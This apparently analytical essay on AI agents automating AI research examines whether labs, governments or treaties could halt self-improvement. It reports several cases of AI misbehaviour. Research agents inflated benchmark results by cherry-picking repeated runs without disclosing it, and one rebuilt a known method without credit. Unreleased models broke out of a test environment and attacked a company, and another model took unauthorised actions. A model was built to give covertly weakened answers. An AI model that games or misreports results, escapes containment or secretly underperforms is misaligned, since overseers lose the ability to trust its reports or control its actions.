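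Small groups can most easily get AI to improve itself by having it change its scaffolding (the code, tools and instructions around the model). Two of the projects listed by Kirgis and colleagues do this. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps the versions that score well on programming tests. An agent that programs better may also be better at rewriting itself, so the gains can build on each other, although parts of the search process never change. In AIDE2, from the company Weco, an outer loop revises the tools and instructions of an agent that runs experiments, and keeps the revisions that score better on separate benchmarks. According to Kirgis and colleagues, agents have beaten human experts at this kind of optimisation.

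Kirgis and colleagues also gave Claude Fable 5 detailed logs of their agents' failures and asked it to fix the scaffolding. It made sweeping changes based on single examples and solved none of the basic problems. One likely reason is that Fable 5 had only a few long runs to learn from, while AIDE2 could test each revision against benchmarks.

Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, has left to start a company based on the idea that agents can do AI research, according to *谷歌Jeff Dean离职创业押注AI自动研究，清华系团队开源35B AI4AI模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. The article also reports that a company working with Tsinghua University has released an open model with 35 billion weights, built for research on AI itself. A fourth-year undergraduate and a doctoral student led the project.

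Training a model of that size in the ordinary way needs about 560 gigabytes of memory, which barely fits on a machine with eight H100s. A university team could therefore use such a model as its research agent and then train the same model on what it had learned, without a frontier lab's help. This would complete the loop, but the loop would sustain itself only if the model were good enough at research to improve its own training.

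### Research without a ready-made score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work that a score cannot measure. They found two teams that had each submitted a paper to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made it public. They gave an agent each paper's main research question, and the original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character.

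Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models and a separate budget for chips. The agents did all the engineering without human help. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to those the human researchers had started with, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, unconvincing tests. The personas agent set aside 42 hours to explore but settled on an approach after 5. AI reviewers found many of the same flaws people later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more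 than half their credit unspent.

The sample is tiny, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether the scaffolding had caused the mistakes, they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Sol made almost all the same mistakes. One difference was that it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost nothing for writing the paper.

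AI-written papers had already passed peer review. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at a major language conference in 2025, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only those that are accepted. Reviewers' decisions are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

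### Rediscovering one good idea

Research agents can also fail when the score is clear. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which agents had to find a new way to train a model after its main training run. The test compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time, about 16 days on eight chips.

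Counted generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO. But it made training much slower. At similar training times, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved only 15% of the gain. The method also seems to have come from older ones that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models' write-ups suggested otherwise. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average without any improvement. The transcripts show that both models recognised that reporting the best run would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up did not mention its own.

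Newer models came out before Owen and Bye published the results. These models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they can innovate. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result despite knowing the method, so they also had trouble carrying out a known idea.

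Fable 5's results may understate what Anthropic can do internally because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. This limit cannot explain Sol's result. But it does mean that the model small groups can buy may be worse at research than the one its developer uses.

The failure in InnovationEval is hard to reconcile with the strong results in TasteVal. Newer models explain some of the difference, since Opus 5.5 was tested only in TasteVal. But Fable 5.1 was tested in both, and in TasteVal it was roughly as good as the best human experts. The difference in tasks probably matters more. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the TasteVal tasks to give quick feedback, and many small choices can add up to a good score. Matching SDPO in InnovationEval required one substantial idea and a careful implementation, and a series of small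 adjustments was not enough.

The same weakness shows up in other work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models averaged 65% when Epoch AI's staff graded them on the staff's regular tasks, which include planning research projects. In political economy, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

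### Which tasks are open to whom

Small groups can already use agents for research in which one machine can test an idea within hours and the score is hard to cheat. This covers making code faster, tuning the training of small models, teaching those models particular skills and improving scaffolding. Such research took little money even before agents were any good at it. METR interviewed two people who had set 25 NanoGPT records between them, and each had spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing in total. Contributors mostly tested ideas on a single chip. One of the two said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Agents can now suggest ideas too, though so far mostly small ones.

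Large labs have little competition on research tasks where each attempt is expensive. OpenRSI, an open project building tests for research agents, lists three sample tasks that take 5,815 to 20,864 H100-hours per attempt. A machine with eight H100s would need 30 to 109 days for one attempt, and agents learn by making many attempts. Heavy use of agents is expensive as well. If five people each used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, they would spend about $66,000 a month at customer prices.

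No one can yet safely rely on an agent to choose a research question, recognise that an approach has failed or find a substantially new method. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which have better models and far more computing than outside testers, say that people still set their research priorities and decide which results to pursue. A large lab can work around this by having hundreds of experienced researchers direct its agents, but a team of five can direct far fewer agents and also has to catch the inflated results.

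These limits could shift within months. Most of the failures described here involved models from mid-2026, and Owen and Bye note that models a year older would have scored far worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

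## Who could order a halt and what the order would reach

A halt is an order that stops self-improvement, while a slowdown only slows it. By December 2026, companies and governments had paused training runs, held back products and cut customers off from models, but nobody had halted AI's contribution to AI research. A company can stop its own work or restrict what its customers do with its models. A state can order companies to stop, and several states can try to do so together.

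### A company stops its own work

In July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI at first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research clusters. It then paused reinforcement learning (training on scored tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller runs continued.

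A company's managers can order such a pause at any time, because they control the chips and employ the staff. But this one did not interrupt the use of AI to develop AI. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents stayed near $150 a day into July, then rose to roughly $600 by late August. OpenAI's researchers therefore relied on agents more heavily around the time of the pause than before.

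The new safeguards may slow research for longer than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the inference it covers, so the same chips can do about 17% less of that inference. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the attack probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million in compute, a small amount for a company with a budget of about $50 billion.

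Anthropic at first argued that its safeguards prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later, Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. One of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

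In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Shelving a release keeps a model from customers, but the developer can still train the next one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

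A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that a lone pause could leave the lead to less careful developers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

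OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants labs to slow down voluntarily until they have common safety standards. But a pause at OpenAI would not bind the start-ups that investors are funding to work on self-improvement. *AI面临失控* (杨, 2026) reports that one of these, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised $650 million and another, Inherent, $50 million.

In July 2026, over 1,100 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and the number later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted a way to slow development later,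 but as Fortune (2026) pointed out, they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

### A provider restricts its customers

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it limited the model's help with building competing frontier models, in areas such as pretraining pipelines, software for training across many chips, and chip design. Fable would give deliberately weakened answers to such requests without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

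The secrecy caused an outcry, and Anthropic dropped it within two days. Flagged requests in its apps now visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and developers who connect to Fable directly get a refusal with a reason. The company said that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). But a hidden limit is worse for researchers than a refusal, because if an experiment fails, they can't tell whether the idea was bad or the assistant's help had been limited.

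Anthropic kept the restriction itself, citing in its *System Card* (2026) the risk of speeding up other developers whose systems are as dangerous as its own but who may lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still uses its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier keeps advancing and the imbalance of power grows. He suggested that anyone who really wants a slowdown should adopt the opposite rule, which would bar the lab with the top model from using it for frontier work but let everyone else do so. Howard does not want a slowdown himself and would rather open self-improvement to as many people as possible.

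The frontier could still advance under Howard's rule, though he claimed that "by definition" it could not. The second-best lab could use the leader's model to overtake the leader. The new leader would then have to stop, and a third lab could pass it.

The earlier example of three groups that learn from each other shows when each rule would work. Each group has an internal feedback of 0.6 and receives 0.25 from each of the other two. The second column below raises only the leader's internal feedback, to 1.1. All the numbers are illustrative.

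| Rule | Network reproduction number if the leader's own feedback is 0.6 | Network reproduction number if it is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| The leader's gains no longer help the others | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| The leader's gains no longer help the leader | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Cutting off the other labs works better than Howard's rule if the leading lab depends on them. But if the leading lab can sustain its own acceleration, cutting off the others won't stop it, and only a rule that binds the leading lab brings the number below 1. So Howard's objection gets stronger as the leading lab automates more of its research.

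Neither rule would work this neatly in practice. Anthropic's classifiers block only one kind of help, and rivals can still learn from its papers and former staff. Under Howard's rule, a leader could still use its second-best model.

Other critics objected to the motive. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the former White House adviser Dean Ball wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, warned that concentrating these capabilities slows science as a whole. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz defended the restriction but called the secrecy a serious mistake. He accepted that competition was probably part of the motive, but thought a company may legitimately refuse to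 help its rivals.

The restriction hardly affects small groups. A university team that fine-tunes an open-weight model on one machine is doing none of the listed kinds of work, though the classifiers could still block it by mistake. A team that wants to link hundreds of scattered machines into one training run is more likely to trigger them. It would then have to make do with Opus 4.8 or switch to another company's model.

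### What the US government can order now

The clearest example of one decision affecting a great many people at once is the US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., the department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for every customer that day.

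The department used export-control law, which lets the government require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Sharing such technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, called a deemed export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

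Officials worried about a way around the safeguards on Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and complained that it had not received detailed written evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal analysis published three days later, concluded that the legal authority was plausible but the facts remained unclear.

The government withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. A letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) also removed the licence requirement for deemed exports. The episode ended in a fragile truce between Anthropic and the administration, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

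The order would have been a weak way to halt self-improvement because it restricted only who could use two finished models. Anthropic could still train new ones, its American staff could lawfully keep using Fable and Mythos for research, and Opus 4.8 stayed on sale. The small groups that relied on Fable lost it overnight, so the order probably reduced their ability to do research more than it reduced Anthropic's.

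The threat of another such order gives the government influence over companies that are formally free to refuse its requests. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'", since the government could impose export controls immediately. DW reported that officials also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

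It is less clear whether the president could make such reviews compulsory, or stop a training run, without a new law. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly require legislation, though they thought older laws could achieve some of its goals. Their most promising candidates included export-control rules, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The legal publication Lawfare also considered whether the president could order compulsory vetting. It dismissed the emergency-powers law fairly easily and left the Defense Production Act as the main possibility.

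On 29 September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could give the government earlier warning of dangerous research, but these commitments give nobody the power to stop it.

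### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they reach into a lab's research.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
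- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable if their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

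Requiring approval before release would do little to stop self-improvement, because a lab can use a model for research without releasing it. The requirement might even encourage secrecy. If approval takes months and internal use doesn't require it, the lab's researchers get the new model long before its customers and smaller rivals.

Only the SAFE AI Act's limit on capability growth directly targets the speed of the feedback. But most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher before then.

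None of the bills would override stronger state laws. In September, the lawmakers behind three state laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### A wait between generations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but called for a slowdown in September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported that call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes what a law might contain. Labs would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators, and the government could block risky training. A lab with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

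In Burtsev's model, the wait would lengthen the feedback delay but leave the reproduction number unchanged. It would therefore slow the cycle, and proportionally more if the cycle is already fast. For a lab with a reproduction number of 1.5 and very high research throughput, if improvements take six months to speed up research, a 75-day wait lengthens the doubling time of a small lead from about 10 months to 14.5. If they take one month, the doubling time rises from 1.7 months to 5.9.

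The wait would therefore matter most in a fast take-off, which is the situation it is meant for. It would probably delay progress less than these figures suggest, because the lab could keep improving its existing models in the meantime. Regulators would also have to define "much stronger", or a lab could avoid triggering the wait by taking several small steps.

Some campaigners want to go further than Amodei and have gone to court rather than wait for Congress. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want the court to block development of the most advanced models. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings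 that AI could threaten humanity.

A court order granting the nonprofits everything they asked for would be the closest thing to a halt by a single decision. Such an order normally binds the companies in the case and those who act with them. It would leave out Chinese developers, American companies that aren't defendants, and every small group.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that the industry's leaders would shape the rules to suit themselves. Critics who share this view think companies that have already built powerful models are asking the state to make it harder for others to do the same. Ball and Howard made a similar complaint about the Fable restrictions.

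The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. A power to block dangerous training would fall mainly on the large labs, since hardly anyone else can afford such training. The wait would also hurt a leader if its closest rivals did not have to wait too. For example, if the leader waited 75 days, a rival that started four months behind and kept its usual pace would end up only about six weeks behind. If everyone had to wait, the labs would stay in roughly the same order.

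Compulsory audits and licences are easier to criticise for protecting the leading labs, because much of their cost is fixed. A lab with billions in revenue can easily afford an audit that could bankrupt a start-up. Limits on distillation and on what customers may build protect the leaders even more directly.

Supporters of government powers answer that voluntary restraint puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic took this position even while it was under the June order. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. This is consistent with concern about safety, and also with the interests of a company that would prefer predictable regulation to another sudden order.

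The Institute for Progress, a think tank that assessed the claims in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, worries about regulatory capture and warns against setting up an apparatus that someone is likely to abuse. Its researchers also stress that a slowdown could mean less economic growth and fewer new medicines. But they fear that if serious harm occurs before regulation is in place, politicians will react with cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

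One proposal is an "if-then" rule. Analysts would identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to making existing AI more widely useful. AI could still improve much faster under this rule than it does today. The rule might appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will improve, because those who expect no intelligence explosion would expect it never to take effect. It would not satisfy those who think developers cannot make superintelligence safe in time and who want to forbid it until they can.

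### Size thresholds and small groups

Lawmakers often use training compute to decide which models a rule covers. California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. A machine with eight H100s would take about 1,000 years to reach California's threshold and about 100 years to reach the EU's.

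| Training | Calculations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s for a month | 8 × 10^21 | No | No |
| INTELLECT-1, trained across three continents | 6 × 10^22 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 3.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

These thresholds exempt small groups completely, as lawmakers intended. Two of the strong open-weight models that small groups can build on also fall below both thresholds, according to estimates of their training compute. A halt that used either threshold would therefore let developers train and publish more models like these.

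Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a developer who modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, a third is about 1.9 × 10^24 calculations, which would take eight H100s about 19 years.

A limit on the size of each training run can also miss research inside the largest labs. A lab could run 1,000 experiments of 10^23 calculations each, using 10^26 in total, without any single run crossing either threshold. Labs spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, and this is the work that agents help with. Agents can also improve their own scaffolding without any training.

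Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but a group with eight chips could still compute for ten years before reaching it. To cover what that group computes in a month, lawmakers would have to set the threshold below 10^22, which would also cover a great deal of ordinary university research.

The US government has also used a definition based on capability. In August 2026, it reportedly completed a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes these as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Such a definition stays relevant as algorithms improve. But nobody can know whether it covers a model until someone tests that model, and regulators might never learn of a model modified by a small group.

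### States acting together

A US law would not bind labs in China, so many advocates of a halt want an international agreement. On 21 September 2026, a group of leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China.

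The leaders asked companies to accept compulsory testing and independent evaluation before deploying a model. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The leaders did not propose giving this institution the power to order anyone to stop.

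A week later, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, asked for more. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the institute's policy director repeated a demand by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, that countries press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel also asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the US and China, and warned them not to shield AI companies from liability in exchange for inspections.

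The September paper from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy is more specific about the powers governments might need. Its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The paper proposes that labs accept embedded auditors and report how far they have automated their research. It also proposes that governments prepare a speed limit for AI progress and ways to halt particular experiments.

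The AI pioneers quoted in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) accept that such an explosion is far from certain. They want governments to prepare anyway because once one begins, "the window for action may close". That is a good argument for building the brake early, but it doesn't settle when to use it. A speed limit would also need an agreed measure of progress, and METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic shows that this is hard to get.

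In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He argued that good outcomes would come from independent, sovereign nations rather than from bureaucratic management. This position does not rule out a direct agreement with China. The Institute for Progress recommends using existing talks between the two governments to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

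At a later meeting, in Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies promised to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, Teige (2026) reported in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. A UN summit on AI safety followed in Barbados on 23 November. The main message Finland's government took from it was that AI development should be human-centred and well governed, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric*.

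The countries behind the September call do have one strong source of leverage, because the Dutch prime minister signed it and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If these countries agreed to stop exporting the machines and servicing those already sold, they could eventually restrict the supply of new AI chips everywhere, including in the United States and China. Labs would keep the chips they already have, so they would be improving software on nearly fixed hardware, which is the starting point of Davidson and Houlden's simulations of very fast progress.

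## Whether a halt would hold

An order to halt self-improvement would have to control existing chips as well as new ones. The argument that a single decision could do this has four premises:

1. Fast feedback needs very large amounts of computing power.
2. A few owners hold that computing power, and one authority can reach all of them.
3. The authority can check whether they comply.
4. Work that the order does not reach stays too slow to matter.

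All four have to stay true for as long as the halt lasts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect that the halt might have to last decades, and they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction reason enough for one.

### How much computing the feedback needs

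Most of the evidence so far fits the first premise, since the clearest case of AI helping to build a better AI researcher is Claude's development on a frontier lab's chips. One objection is that researchers could have developed about half of 36 important innovations on eight H100s. But an innovation speeds up AI research only when somebody uses it to build a better research agent, which has usually taken far more chips.

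A more serious objection is that labs may already have done the necessary training. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty mainly to limit training, but they warn that once a model can automate much of AI research, an authority must also control what people use it for. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously good enough for this to matter. That judgement is now out of date, since METR's staff think AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

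A halt that began today would therefore have to keep labs from using current models for AI research while customers kept using them for other work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists three powers an authority might need: to restrict training, to restrict the further training of finished models, and to restrict running them. Restrictions on running models are the hardest to enforce, because it is much easier to see that a lab is training a new model than to see what it is using an existing one for.

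A defender of the premise can reply that many agents need many chips, so a lab will struggle to run a million AI researchers in secret if inspectors monitor its data centres. This reply does not apply to five people with 50 agents, so for groups of that size the argument depends on the fourth premise.

### How many groups have to stop

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American companies, so one government could order them all to halt if it had the legal power.

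Epoch AI also finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier labs. An order that named only the labs would leave most of the world's AI chips available to others, so a halt would also have to bind the chips' owners.

A halt would also have to reach owners outside the United States. Scher and colleagues guess that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. No existing authority can prevent this. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but that gives neither government power over the other's labs.

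The draft treaty would create the missing authority. The US and China would form a council that acts only when both agree. Training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 calculations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country could block them. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately tighten the limits for 30 days. A single decision could then tighten a halt, but creating one would first require agreement between rival governments and enforcement in many other countries.

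How many groups must stop also depends on how they learn from each other. In the earlier example, three equal groups each have an internal feedback of 0.6 and receive 0.25 from each of the others. Suppose instead there are eleven equal groups with the same internal feedback, each receiving only 0.05 from each of the others. Both networks start with a reproduction number of 1.1. All these numbers are assumed.

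| Groups stopped | Three groups | Eleven groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 3 | – | 0.95 |

With three groups, stopping any one brings the number below 1. With eleven, three must stop. Stopping just one of the eleven would slow growth but not halt it. In Burtsev's approximation for numbers slightly above 1, the growth rate of a small gain is roughly proportional to the excess over 1, so a fall from 1.1 to 1.05 about halves the rate.

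Real groups are not equal, which could make a halt easier. Suppose one large lab has an internal feedback of 0.9 and ten small groups have 0.3 each. Each small group receives 0.4 from the lab and gives back 0.04, and the small groups learn nothing from each other. The reproduction number is again 1.1. Stopping the lab lowers it to 0.3. If the lab kept running, six of the ten small groups would have to stop to bring the number below 1. The example is realistic in that small groups depend heavily on models from larger developers, but unrealistic in having only one large lab. There are several large developers, in at least two countries, and they also learn from each other.

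Progress would also continue below 1. At 0.85, each new gain leads to further gains that add up to 5.7 times its size.

### Checking compliance

The third premise is most plausible for large data centres, which are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Under the draft treaty, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and put it in a declared facility. They would keep a register of the chips' types, quantities, locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Inside the facilities, they could use cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match.

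If a government suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the council approved, inspectors would get access within 24 hours. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

The rules for training would depend on its size:

| Calculations used | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approved methods only, inspectors on site |
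| Over 10^24 | Banned |
| Over 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

Developers could not have trained Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek-V3.2 under these rules. The university team could keep its eight H100s, which would take about five weeks of continuous training to reach the lowest threshold.

Barnett and colleagues grade how ready the technology is for each measure a halt might need. Tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres get a high grade. Moving chips into declared data centres gets a medium grade, since it would take significant effort. Monitoring through mechanisms built into the chips, monitoring by software, and controls on consumer computers all get a low grade. The grades do not cover political obstacles. They suggest that governments could start checking the largest sites fairly soon, but would lack good tools if a halt later had to cover much smaller machines.

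Scher and colleagues expect each of the two governments to distrust the other's declarations and suspect it of hiding chips, so their treaty allows both to keep using their own intelligence services. They reply to doubts about feasibility with precedents from arms control. Under START I, for example, the US and the Soviet Union, later Russia, carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Inspecting AI chips would be harder in one respect, because inspectors would need to know what the chips are computing as well as how many there are.

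*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines the possibilities and limits of checks between the United States and China. But in July 2026, even the staff who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (full text in Clark, *Import AI 467*).

### Whether rivals would stop willingly

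Enforcement would be easier if the labs wanted to stop. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and uses game theory to examine what would make such a pause possible.

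In the model, two companies develop a technology until they choose to stop, and they cannot restart. The more advanced the leading company's technology is, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. If another month of development would permanently raise a company's profits by 2% and carry a 1% risk of disaster, the company continues whatever its rival does. If the month would instead raise profits by 1% and carry a 2% risk, the company prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

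If each company immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk starts to exceed the gain, even without an authority to enforce a halt. The first to stop knows that its rival will notice and, with nobody left to race, will also prefer to stop.

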